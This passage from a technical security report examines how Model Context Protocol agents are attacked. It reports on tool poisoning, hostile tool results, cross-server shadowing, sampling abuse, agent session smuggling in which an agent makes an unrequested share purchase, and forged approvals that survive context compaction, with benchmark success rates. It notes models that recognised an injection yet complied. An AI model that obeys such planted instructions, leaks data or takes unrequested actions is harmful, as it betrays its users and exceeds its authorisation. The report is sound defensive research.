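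where HMAC is a widely used kind of MAC and ‖ means joining the fields in a fixed format. The server sends P, D, E, S and T together as `requestState`. On the retry, it computes the code again and compares it with T. It then compares P with the caller's token, D with the new request and E with the clock, and uses S only if everything matches.

| What an attacker tries | Why the server rejects it |
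|---|---|
| Changing the files in the state to `/etc/passwd` | T doesn't match the altered data |
| Sending Alice's `requestState` with Bob's token | P is Alice |
| Attaching it to a call that deletes other files | D doesn't match the new arguments |
| Sending it the next day | E has passed |

A MAC doesn't hide the state, so a server also needs to encrypt any state that contains confidential data. Körbächer adds that the server should read the state as plain data. Some programming languages can rebuild program objects from a string, and an attacker who controls that string may be able to run code on the server.

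These checks don't guarantee that a `requestState` works only once. Suppose the tool pays a €50 refund after the user confirms. If the client sends the same retry twice before the expiry time, the unchanged string passes every check both times, and the server pays €100 in total.

To prevent this, the server can add a random one-time number to the protected data and record it as used before paying. All copies of the server need to share that record. They must also check and record the number in a single operation, or two copies that receive the retry at the same moment could both find it unused. The server can delete the record after the expiry time, since the string no longer works by then. The server again needs some shared storage, but only for operations that must not happen twice.

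### What the Python and TypeScript kits provide

The two most downloaded official SDKs handle `requestState` differently, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation pages *request_state* (Python) and *server/requestStateCodec* (TypeScript version 2 beta).

| | Python SDK | TypeScript SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by default | Yes, with the standard `MCPServer` class | No, the developer has to add it |
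| Method | Encryption that also detects changes (AES-256-GCM) | MAC only (HMAC-SHA256), so the client can read the state |
| Default lifetime | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tied to | Principal, method, tool, arguments and server name | Whatever the developer specifies, or nothing |
| Single use | Not enforced | Not enforced |

Developers who use the Python SDK's low-level server class have to add the protection themselves. By default, the standard class creates its key when the program starts and keeps it in that process. This is secure, but if a retry reaches another copy of the server, that copy rejects it. An operator running several copies therefore has to give them all the same key.

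The example in the TypeScript documentation ties the state to the method and the OAuth client ID. Alice and Bob share a client ID if they use the same hosted assistant, so the server would accept Alice's `requestState` from Bob. The example also leaves out the tool name and arguments. A developer who copied it unchanged would have a valid MAC but less protection than the MCP specification recommends.

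### Whether handles create a new kind of flaw

Alexander argues that handles appear in more places than session IDs did, but don't create a new class of vulnerability. The main evidence is that the Python SDK failed to check who owned a session. The fix recorded by OSV compares the caller with the session's creator, and the same check prevents handle hijacking.

Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells security software for employees' computers, and published her analysis in May, two months before the final specification. She writes that, unlike handles, the old session IDs were bound to a user, network address or encrypted connection and checked centrally by the protocol. But as late as March 2026, most official SDKs didn't tie sessions to users. Pik also writes that stealing a session required access to the server's session store, but an ID copied from a log could be enough.

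Her point about visibility is stronger. Hostile text can persuade the model to reveal a handle or use a different one, which wasn't possible with session IDs because the model never saw them. An ownership check prevents a stranger from using a revealed handle, but it can't stop the model from choosing the wrong one of the user's own handles. That problem existed before the new version, since an agent connected to GitHub could always be misled into merging the wrong pull request. It now also affects baskets, browsers and other temporary state that servers used to keep in sessions.

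### Who has to do the checking

In *The New MCP Specification*, Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the new version leaves developers to build critical security boundaries. Akamai sells protection for web services. Pik and Kale make similar arguments. Kale has spent two years building agent systems that use MCP.

An SDK can't distinguish a handle such as `basket_id` from other text, because the protocol treats them the same way. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, the documentation of a toolkit with optional storage for handles, notes that there is no official test suite for them. When the Python SDK failed to check who owned a session, one new release corrected the fault for most affected servers, but when servers fail to check who owns a basket, each server's developer has to correct their own code.

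But developers already had to do much of this work. If their SDK didn't tie sessions to users, they had to write that check themselves. Servers that returned issue numbers or customer IDs also needed ownership checks, whether or not they had sessions.

The claim is weaker for `requestState`. Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification tells developers to verify state objects but gives no standard or implementation for doing so. Their analysis appeared on 25 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026), so it couldn't cover the final specification. The final version prescribes no single format, but it names two suitable methods and lists the fields to include. The Python SDK now handles most of this by default. The TypeScript SDK leaves more of it to developers, which is closer to Akamai's description.

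Pik and Kale also argue that enforcement has moved to the endpoint (the user's computer), where network security tools can't monitor it. This is mostly wrong for handles on remote servers. The server has to check ownership, because it can identify who created the basket. The handle also travels in the body of an HTTP request, which a company's gateway can inspect if it decrypts the traffic. The argument applies better to stdio servers, whose messages never cross the network.

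### Metadata supplied by the client

Every MCP message can include a `_meta` field for additional information. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could use it to send values such as `"tenant": "admin"` and `"authenticated": true`. A tenant is a customer organisation whose data a shared server keeps separate from other customers' data. If a server accepted these values without checking them, the attacker could gain administrator access with a single request.

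They are right that nothing in the protocol signs `_meta`, so a client can write whatever it likes there. But they are wrong to present the field as new. Version 2025-11-25 already reserved certain names in it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for TypeScript developers. Also, `tenant` and `authenticated` have no meaning in MCP, so they would affect only a server whose developer had written code to trust them.

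The new version makes `_meta` more important, because clients must now state the protocol version and their capabilities there in every request. A client should also give its name and software version. The Model Context Protocol overview warns that nobody verifies this name, and advises against using it for security decisions. A client that misstates its capabilities mostly harms itself, since the server may then send it questions it can't handle.

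A server that used to look up a user's tenant once, at the start of a session, now needs it for every request. The most likely mistake is to let the client supply the tenant in `_meta`. The safe source is the verified token, as with the user ID in the basket example.

Akamai's researchers raise a related concern about HTTP headers. Requests now repeat the method and tool name in headers so that a gateway can allow or block a call without reading the body. An attacker could write `search` in the header and `delete_files` in the body. This would work only if the gateway trusted the header and the server behind it didn't check that the header and body matched. The TypeScript SDK's new HTTP handler does check, and rejects requests where they differ.

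### Flaws found since July 2026

No CVE appears to have been published so far for a flaw in handle or `requestState` code. This is weak evidence that such code is safe, because the new version is only four months old. Handle checks are also part of each server's own tools, and a company that finds a mistake in its private server can fix it without publishing anything.

Researchers and maintainers have found other flaws in the software that supports the new version. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for the TypeScript SDK, summarised in KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One of them, CVE-2026-111770, sent one client's replies to another. It affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the SDK's server package, which supports both the new protocol version and older ones. The flaw shows that replies can still reach the wrong client in software written for MCP without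 sessions, but it doesn't show that removing sessions caused the mix-up.

CVE-2026-111771 weakens the protection of handles indirectly. Affected servers accepted tokens that a login service had issued for a different service. Suppose Alice has also given a token to a service that Bob runs. Bob could present that token to the shop's server, which would treat him as Alice, so checking that the basket belongs to Alice would not stop him.

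Version 2.3.0 of the server package contains fixes for both flaws, but developers also have to change their code for the first flaw and a setting for the second. According to KIberblick, three of the five advisories require such additional work.

### Old and new versions side by side

There seems to be no public count of servers that still use older MCP versions. Download figures don't provide one, because TypeScript SDK version 2 continues to use the old protocol unless the developer turns on the new one, according to the Model Context Protocol guide. A developer can therefore install the latest SDK and still run a server with sessions.

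Kale writes that the new version was in production from the first day and that Sentry and Linear, two customers of the cloud company Cloudflare, adopted it right away. But the release announcement Kale links to quotes a Cloudflare director as saying that these customers "can adopt it on day zero", which doesn't establish that they did.

MCP had no transitional version with both sessions and handles, but a program can support several versions at once. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a server that supports four older versions alongside the new one. A client that supports both old and new versions can use the new one where possible and fall back to the old handshake elsewhere.

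An operator who runs both protocol versions may have to protect session IDs as well as handles. If Alice's old client opens a session on such a server, an attacker who has her session ID can also use the old protocol, even if everyone else has moved to the new version. Alice can avoid this risk by updating to a client that no longer opens sessions. The operator can remove the risk for everyone by refusing old connections or by serving older clients without sessions, which the TypeScript SDK's new HTTP handler does by default.

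## Messages that servers send to clients

In MCP, the client normally sends a request and the server answers it, but a server can also send messages of its own. An attacker who runs or has broken into a server can use these messages without stealing a session ID or handle, because the user's client is already connected to it. People often call all these messages "push", although clients handle them in different ways.

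| Message | Examples | What the client does | Can its text reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change notification | The list of tools has changed; a resource (a file or other data the server offers) has changed | Fetches the new list or resource | The notice has no text for the model, but what the client fetches does |
| Request to the client | Ask the user a question (elicitation); run the model (sampling); list the user's working directories (roots) | Shows the question, runs the server's prompt, or returns the list | Yes for sampling, where the server writes the prompt; an elicitation question goes to the user |
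| Progress or log message | A percentage completed; an error report | Can display it or save it in a log | Only if the host adds it to the context |

Progress and log messages belong to a call that is still running. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, under version 2026-07-28 a server may send log messages only for requests in which the client asked for them.

### How a changed tool list reaches the model

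The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers uses the example of a task-board server that gains a new tool, `sprint_report`.

1. The server adds the tool and sends the client a `tools/list_changed` notification.
2. The client sends a new `tools/list` request.
3. The server returns the current list, with a description of each tool.
4. The host puts the new descriptions in the context of the next request to the model.
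5. On that turn the model may call `sprint_report`, or follow whatever else the description tells it to do.

In version 2025-11-25, the notice contained only a method name. The new version adds an ID that shows which subscription the notice belongs to. A filter that searched these notices for hostile text would find nothing, because the text arrives in step 3. The danger is that the client may load the new text without showing anyone what changed, even if it describes a tool that the user approved under an older description.

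Blocking the notice wouldn't help much either, because the server can change its list without announcing it, and the client will receive the new descriptions the next time it fetches the list.

### Questions for the user

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes of elicitation. In form mode, the client shows the user fields to fill in and passes the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client shows the user a web address to open in a browser. The user enters the information there, so neither the client nor the model sees it.

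Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. A malicious server can ignore that rule, and a client may not recognise a password field with a misleading label. The client must therefore show which server is asking, let the user edit the answers before sending them, and offer a clear way to decline, but the attack still works if the user sends the credentials.

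URL mode allows a phishing attack even when the server is honest. Suppose the server can connect to its users' calendar accounts, and Bob wants to read Alice's calendar.

1. Bob calls a tool that needs a calendar. The server returns a web address for connecting an account.
2. Bob sends the address to Alice, who uses the same server.
3. Alice opens it and gives her consent, believing that she is connecting her calendar for her own use.
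4. The calendar service issues a token for Alice's account, and the server stores it under Bob's name.
5. Bob's agent can now read Alice's calendar.

This can work without fooling a model. The specification requires the server to check that the person who opens the address is the one who made the original request. It suggests sending the user first to a page on the server's own site, which compares the browser's login with the user of the MCP client, and only then to the calendar service.

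### Asking the user's model for a completion

Sampling lets a server use the client's language model. For example, a server that summarises files can send the client a prompt containing a file. The client runs the prompt and returns the model's answer. The server needs no model or provider account of its own, and the user pays for the computation.

The server writes the messages, can propose a system prompt and sets a maximum length for the answer. *Sampling* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows the client to change or ignore the system prompt. It also recommends, but does not require, that clients let the user read, edit or refuse each request and review the answer before it goes back to the server.

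A server can also ask the client to include context from all other connected servers. A client that complies could reveal one server's data to another, which MCP's design otherwise prevents. The client may ignore the request, and the maintainers have deprecated the option, which still works but which they plan to remove.

### Unit 42's attacks on a coding assistant

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling on a widely used coding assistant that it doesn't name. The researchers built a malicious server with a tool called `code_summarizer`, which used sampling to produce real summaries but added hidden instructions to the prompt. They assumed the assistant and its model worked correctly and only the server was hostile. In each test, the user asked for a summary of a source code file.

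In the first attack, the server added a request for a fictional story. The model wrote the summary and about 1,000 extra words, all charged to the user. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw only a normal summary, but the server also received the story. An attacker could use the same method to get other work done at the user's expense.

The second attack was meant to outlast the call. The hidden text told the model to include an instruction in its answer, so the instruction became part of the conversation. When the user later asked for improvements to the code, the assistant replied in pirate speak, although no tools were used.

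In the third, the hidden text led the model to call a `writeFile` tool and save its answer to a file on the user's computer. The summary mentioned the file, but in a place where the user was unlikely to notice it.

Unit 42 gives no success rates, and it warns that other applications may display the full output or have other safeguards. The second and third attacks didn't strictly need sampling. A malicious server writes its own tool results, so it could have put the pirate instruction there directly. It also supplied the `writeFile` tool, and a server running on the user's machine can usually write files without a model's help. The third attack would be more serious if the tool belonged to a different server, as Unit 42 notes it could, because the attacker would gain access they didn't already have. The first attack makes the most use of sampling, since the model's work goes straight back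 to the server.

Unit 42 recommends scanning prompts for suspicious phrases, limiting the length and number of requests, and asking the user before any tool runs. Scanning catches only wording that the defender expects. A length limit suited to a short summary would have cut off most of the 1,000-word story, no matter how the attacker phrased the request.

### What version 2026-07-28 changed

Under the older rules, a server could announce a new tool list without the client subscribing, according to Model Context Protocol's *ToolListChangedNotification*, written for Kotlin developers. Now the client has to open a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) lists four things a client can ask to be notified of changes to: the list of tools, the list of prompts (ready-made templates), the list of resources, and particular resources. The server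 first confirms which of these changes it will report and must not report any others.

This lets the client choose which notices it receives, but a client that wants an up-to-date tool list will subscribe to the notice that leads it to load new descriptions.

Servers may now make requests, such as elicitation or sampling, only while they are processing a request from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* (proposal SEP-2260) argues that the client can then judge what the requested information is for. Its author searched GitHub and found only one project that sent requests at other times, a contrived example the author had written, so the rule required almost no changes from honest developers.

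Zavodchik and colleagues list unsolicited server prompts among the risks that the new version eliminates, but it eliminates only those sent when no request is in progress. A malicious server can wait until the agent next calls one of its tools. All three of Unit 42's attacks took place during a call that the user had asked for, so SEP-2260 wouldn't have stopped any of them. The agent may also make such a call without being asked, perhaps because of hostile text it has read elsewhere.

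Clients still have the code that answers these requests. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python, sampling and elicitation requests now arrive inside results but go to the same client functions as before. A client that used to run sampling requests without showing them to the user will still do so unless its developer changes it.

The maintainers also deprecated sampling as a whole. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots sampling and logging* gives complexity and low adoption as the main reasons, and adds that removal would reduce the risk of prompt injection and data theft. Sampling will remain in the specification until at least 28 July 2027, and removing it will require a separate proposal. Servers are supposed to call a model provider directly instead. The server's operator then pays for the model, so a server can't use up the user's quota this way, but the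 user can no longer review prompts that may contain their files.

Since servers no longer replay missed messages, the client has to repeat an interrupted call under a new number. If the tool had already sent an email before the connection broke, the repeated call could send it again. Change notices can get lost too, so a client that reconnects has to fetch the tool list again to find out whether it changed.

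### When a cached tool list is out of date

Many clients and servers have trouble keeping a stream open for a long time. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, therefore proposed giving each list a lifetime, so that clients without a stream would know when to fetch it again. The server states the lifetime in milliseconds in a field called `ttlMs`. The client treats the list as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

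where t_received is the time at which the list arrived. With a lifetime of five minutes, if the server changes its tools one minute after the client fetched the list, a client without a subscription can go on using the old list for another four minutes. A change notice ends the lifetime immediately. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) also lets a client fetch the list early, for instance after an unexpected error, or keep using an expired list if the server can't be reached.

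The delay does little harm when a server withdraws a tool, because the server can refuse further calls. It is a bigger problem when a tool's description is hostile. Suppose an attacker controls an honest company's server for ten minutes, adds an instruction to one tool's description and sets the tool list's lifetime to a day. Even after the company repairs the server, clients that fetched the list during those ten minutes may keep giving the hostile description to their models until the next day. Subscribed clients would drop it sooner if the repaired server sent a notice.

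McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value. This is fair for clients that set their own maximum. The specification doesn't set a maximum, so a client that accepts the server's value unchecked has no protection.

Gateways can lengthen the delay. Aklivity's *Listing Cache* describes a gateway that keeps tool lists for five minutes by default. The client starts counting a list's lifetime only when it receives the list. If a gateway sends a list it has held for almost five minutes and labels it with a new five-minute lifetime, the client could be using descriptions that are nearly ten minutes old.

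A second field, `cacheScope`, determines who may receive a stored copy. A gateway may give a "public" list to any user, even if the server required a login to fetch it. If a developer wrongly marks a personalised list as public, Bob may see descriptions of tools meant only for Alice. The server must still check his access when he tries to call them. Public caching would also spread the hostile description in the earlier example to people who had not contacted the server during the attack. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python SDK marks every result as private and immediately out of date by default, which avoids both problems.

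### Events delivered into a running agent

Some products use notifications to send text to the model. Claude Code, for example, has a feature called channels, which is still a research preview. A channel is an MCP server on the user's machine that receives outside events, such as a Telegram message or an alert about a failed software build, and passes them into an open session. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, Claude Code puts the text in the context inside a tag that names the channel. The model may respond by reading files or running commands. If events arrive while the model is busy, Claude Code holds them and delivers them together on the next turn.

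CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, also injects channel messages into the context. CodeBuddy's *Channels reference* gives an example in which the tag names the sender as well as the channel. Such a tag identifies a message's source, but the model may still follow a hostile instruction in the message.

The main protection is to check the sender before the message reaches the model. Claude Code's Telegram and Discord channels keep a list of approved senders, and Anthropic describes how a user gets onto it:

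1. The user sends any message to the bot that serves the channel.
2. The bot replies with a pairing code.
3. The user approves the code in the Claude Code session.
4. The channel adds the user's account ID to the list and silently drops messages from everyone else.

The iMessage channel automatically accepts messages from the user's own addresses, and the user can add other people. Anthropic tells developers to check the individual sender rather than the chat room, because otherwise anyone in an approved group could give the agent instructions. The user must turn on each channel for each session, and organisations can block channels altogether.

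These checks rely on the chat service to establish who sent a message, but a channel that accepts web requests has to do this itself. Anthropic's sample program looks for an approved name in the `X-Sender` header. This is enough for a demonstration, but any program that can reach the port and knows the name can write the same header. A channel open to other machines would need a secret or a digital signature.

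Even a reliable sender may pass on text that someone else wrote. A build system on the approved list might send an alert that quotes the title of a proposed code change, and an outsider could have put an instruction in that title.

With the newer version of its MCP client software, Claude Code doesn't accept channel servers that use protocol version 2026-07-28. Anthropic doesn't explain why in its documentation, but channel events are not among the four kinds of notice that clients can subscribe to in that protocol version. For now, developers who want to push channel events have to use an older protocol version.

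### Approving actions from a phone

A channel can also forward Claude Code's permission questions to a chat app, so the user can approve a command while away from the computer. Each question has a five-letter ID, and Claude Code accepts a yes or no only if it comes with the ID of an open question. The user can also answer at the terminal, and whichever answer arrives first counts.

The ID matches an answer to its question but doesn't show who is answering, because everyone who can read the chat can see it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to offer this feature only if their channel authenticates senders. Anyone on the approved list can allow the agent to run a command on the user's machine.

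The approver also needs to see what they are approving. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.211 cut the preview of a tool's input after about 200 characters, so a long harmless beginning could hide a destructive ending. Later versions show each part of the input in full if it is no longer than 3,500 characters, and otherwise show its beginning and end. They also neutralise invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, since both can disguise a command as a different one. An attacker could still hide something in the middle of a very long command, but the preview now shows how many characters are omitted.

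## Poisoned context within a session

Context poisoning means placing false or hostile text in the context to affect later turns. The attacker doesn't need a session ID or handle, because the host adds the text to the model's input.

### Why text from turn 3 still matters at turn 30

Let C_t be the context after turn t. Each turn adds to it:

C_t = C_(t−1) ‖ m_t ‖ a_t ‖ r_t

where m_t is the user's message (empty if the agent is working on its own), a_t is the model's tool call, r_t is the result, and ‖ means joining. C_0 holds the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Each context contains the whole of the previous one, so a hostile sentence that arrives in r_3 is also in C_4, C_5 and every context after that. When the model chooses its action at turn 30, it reads the sentence for the 27th time.

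*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for attacks on MCP, treats each action as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the whole context. If a hostile sentence had an independent 2% chance of taking effect on each turn, its chance of taking effect at least once in 27 turns would be 1 − 0.98^27, or about 42%. Real turns aren't independent, since a model that has ignored a sentence once may well ignore it again. But the situation also changes, so a sentence about outgoing mail can do nothing for 20 turns and then take effect when the user asks the agent to send an email.

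Even after the host drops the tool result that contained the poisoned sentence, a copy may remain in the model's earlier answers or in saved memory that the host loads into later conversations.

*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) describes a laboratory attack on the KV cache, the intermediate calculations that a model stores to avoid processing the same input twice. The researchers altered an image so that it influenced the stored calculations for a later summary. After the system had removed the image, the attack still reached one of its goals in 97% of tests and another in 81%. The attack requires a system that keeps those calculations. If a host sends the summary to the model again as plain text, the image's influence would not carry over in this way.

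### Why models confuse data with instructions

Parameterised queries stop a database from treating what a user typed as a command. Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

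Hosts label each message as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models represent these sources internally and found that they identify the source of a text by its style rather than its label. A command on a web page can therefore work because it reads like a user's message. The researchers also planted fabricated reasoning in prompts and tool results, which models mistook for their own. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with almost never without the fabricated reasoning.

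### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, so the hostile text is already in C_0 before the user asks for anything.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read two private files first, pass their contents in an extra argument, and not mention doing so. In a vulnerable application, the user gets the requested sum and the server receives the contents of the files.

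In the newest large measurement, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 configurations: 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They connected each agent to a malicious server and to an honest server with tools for files and web requests. They also planted a secret in a file and set up a recording server to stand in for the attacker. Across 45 attack scenarios, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 completed tests, or 22.9%.

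| Model (7 of the 18) | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Not every success leaked data. The secret reached the recording server in 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. Most of the other successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which were dummies that forwarded nothing. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put in those calls.

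The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block some scenarios. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

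Newer models aren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor, although the newest Claude models did far better than the previous generation. A model can also recognize an attack and still comply with it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted.

Comparable figures for finished applications are older, from November 2025, when Huang and colleagues tested seven applications with four poisoned tools. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor, a code editor, was unsafe in all four tests. Cline blocked three attacks but ran a script from the internet in the fourth test. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI were each safe in three tests and partly safe in one.

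Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because Cursor ran with its default mix of models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also credit Sonnet 4.5's refusals for protecting the files in three applications. The application can still matter through what it shows the user. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument before a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones, so they could easily approve a call without noticing the stolen text.

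Earlier figures were higher, reaching 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini in MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark. They aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because MCPTox counted the calls that models produced and didn't check whether those calls ran.

### Hostile tool results

A tool result enters the context later than a tool description, but many more people can supply its text, including anyone who can email the user.

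Birhan and colleagues tested crafted tool results on nine models, with 15 runs per model. The attacks succeeded 61.5% of the time on average. The rate was 20% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 47% for GPT-5.5, and 100% for Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. The benchmark also reports 26.7% for "tool poisoning", but it uses that name for fabricated validation results, so the figure isn't comparable with Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9%.

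Low success rates for fixed attack texts can understate the risk, because a real attacker can revise a text that fails. *IterInject* (2026) tests automated revision on four models. The starting texts succeeded in 19 of 992 cases, and repeated revision raised the total to 635. Out of 248 cases per model, successes rose from 1 to 86 for GLM-5.1 and from 8 to 237 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The experiment didn't include a Claude or GPT model, so it doesn't show how far revision would raise the rates for those models.

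How much hostile text influences a model can also depend on when the model reads it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the hostile text was in the first tool result, four when it was in the second, two when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth. The model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is old and small.

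A malicious server can also delay its attack. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) describes servers that behave normally for the first N − 1 calls and attack at call N, by which time a check made at installation is out of date. Birhan and colleagues tested tools that changed their behaviour after gaining trust, and these attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time on average.

The user may not notice an attack. According to *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), an attack's trace in the final answer depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. If it does, the user gets the answer they expected.

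### How one server can affect another server's tools

A malicious server can change how the model uses an honest server's tools, because the model reads text from all the servers in one context. Researchers call this shadowing. Suppose Alice has connected her agent to a trusted mail server and to a weather server that an attacker controls.

1. The host loads both servers' tool descriptions. The weather tool's description contains a hidden instruction to copy all outgoing mail to a certain address.
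2. Alice asks the agent to email a contract to her lawyer.
3. The model calls the mail server's `send` tool and adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient.
4. The mail server receives a valid request with Alice's token and sends the email to both people.

The agent never called the weather tool. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that the malicious server doesn't contact the trusted one either, so the servers' logs may show no connection between them. Withdrawing permission only from the weather server's tools wouldn't help. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this in a formal model of a similar attack, where the harmful call goes to the trusted server.

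Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment measures this kind of influence indirectly. Only the honest server's web tools could reach their recording server. The agent contacted the recording server in 742 tests, or about 8%, so in those tests text from the malicious server led the agent to use the honest server's tools to contact the attacker.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 61.3%, for attacks that spread between MCP servers, compared with 19.7% for agents without MCP. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are several generations old. Birhan and colleagues report only 0.7% for "tool shadowing", a different attack in which the malicious server registers tools that stand in for legitimate ones.

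### Agent session smuggling

Another agent's reply enters the context much like a tool result, but the other agent can also hold a conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack that exploits this and named it agent session smuggling. It concerns Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to agents run by other organisations. A2A exchanges can be stateful, meaning both agents remember earlier messages.

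1. The user's agent sends a normal request to a remote agent, which is malicious.
2. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra questions or instructions.
3. The user's agent responds to them, perhaps by revealing information or calling its own tools.
4. The remote agent returns the answer to the original request.
5. The user sees only the final answer.

The remote agent can use a model to adapt each message to the last reply, whereas a hostile document has to be written entirely in advance.

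Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a research assistant attacks a financial assistant. In both, the user asked for market news, and the financial assistant passed the request on to the research assistant.

In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant gradually revealed its chat history, its developer's instructions, and its tools and their input formats. The chat history was sensitive because the user had just looked up an investment portfolio.

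In the second, the research assistant sent supposed processing requirements along with the news. The financial assistant carried out four extra actions and bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as expected.

Unit 42's developer interface displayed all these steps, but the researchers expect an ordinary chat application would hide them. The attack required the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. The share purchase also required the attacker to know about the `buy_stock` tool and the financial assistant to be able to trade without asking the user. An approval prompt outside the model's control could have stopped the purchase.

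The researchers say they found no vulnerability in A2A itself. The attack exploits an agent's trust in its partner and could affect any protocol with stateful conversations. They had not seen it used in the wild. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that it can work.

In a rough measure of a related attack, Shaikh and Montaruli found that hostile text passed between agents in 16 of 120 tests. Those agents worked together in one framework, not across organisations.

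Unit 42 argues that this attack isn't possible in MCP, because MCP servers generally keep no history and don't rely on AI models. That describes typical servers, but a malicious operator can run a model behind an MCP server, store earlier calls and adapt each result. The server's main limitation is that it has to wait for the agent to call it or resume a request.

### When a summary drops the source

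After compaction, the new context is:

C_new = instructions ‖ S(C_t)

where S(C_t) is the summary. If S(C_t) contains a claim but not its source, later turns can't recover where the claim came from.

According to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the compaction prompt in OpenAI's coding agent Codex has instructions to record progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. It has no instruction to record where each piece of information came from.

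Summaries can introduce false information into a session without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had two small models summarise their own work on simulated office and coding tasks. False statements that an action was authorised appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. When Chu replaced these statements with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell only from 17 to 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

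### A forged message that survives summarisation

An attacker can make such errors far more likely. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested an attack on coding agents that turns a line on a web page into a false memory that the user consented.

1. The agent fetches a page with a line formatted like a message from the user. It claims that the user has already approved a certain command.
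2. When the context fills up, the agent's software joins all the messages into one string, with a plain-text label before each to show who wrote it. The forged line carries the same label as the user's real messages.
3. The model writing the summary records the approval as the user's own.
4. The software discards the history, including the evidence that the line came from a web page.
5. The agent continues from the summary and may run the command.

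In five coding agents that join messages this way, the summary attributed the approval to the user in 87% to 100% of runs, with 15 runs per agent. In four others, including Codex and Gemini CLI, it never did. Those agents pass the messages to the summarising model with each sender recorded in a separate field, which text on a web page can't change. Results were similar across three models, so the difference between agents came mainly from their software. In pi, one of the affected agents, summarising five times in a row neither removed the false approval nor made it more common.

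A false memory didn't always lead to action. In tests with pi's summaries, the agent ran the command in all five runs with a context of about 26,000 tokens (word fragments), but in only two of five with 263,000, where the approval was one detail among many.

Dabirsiaghi also ran pi in complete sessions with a scripted user. In the six sessions with the forged line, pi ran the command in three, each time only after compaction. In five otherwise identical sessions without the line, it ran the command once, before compaction. These samples are small. Pi also runs commands without asking the user, so an agent with enforced approvals would have had another safeguard.

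The agent was partly protected when the history included a careful inspection that ended in refusal. In that case, it ran the command in only one of 40 runs with forged text, because the summary usually kept the warning. The warning was missing from the summary in the three successful live attacks.

### False data that looks genuine

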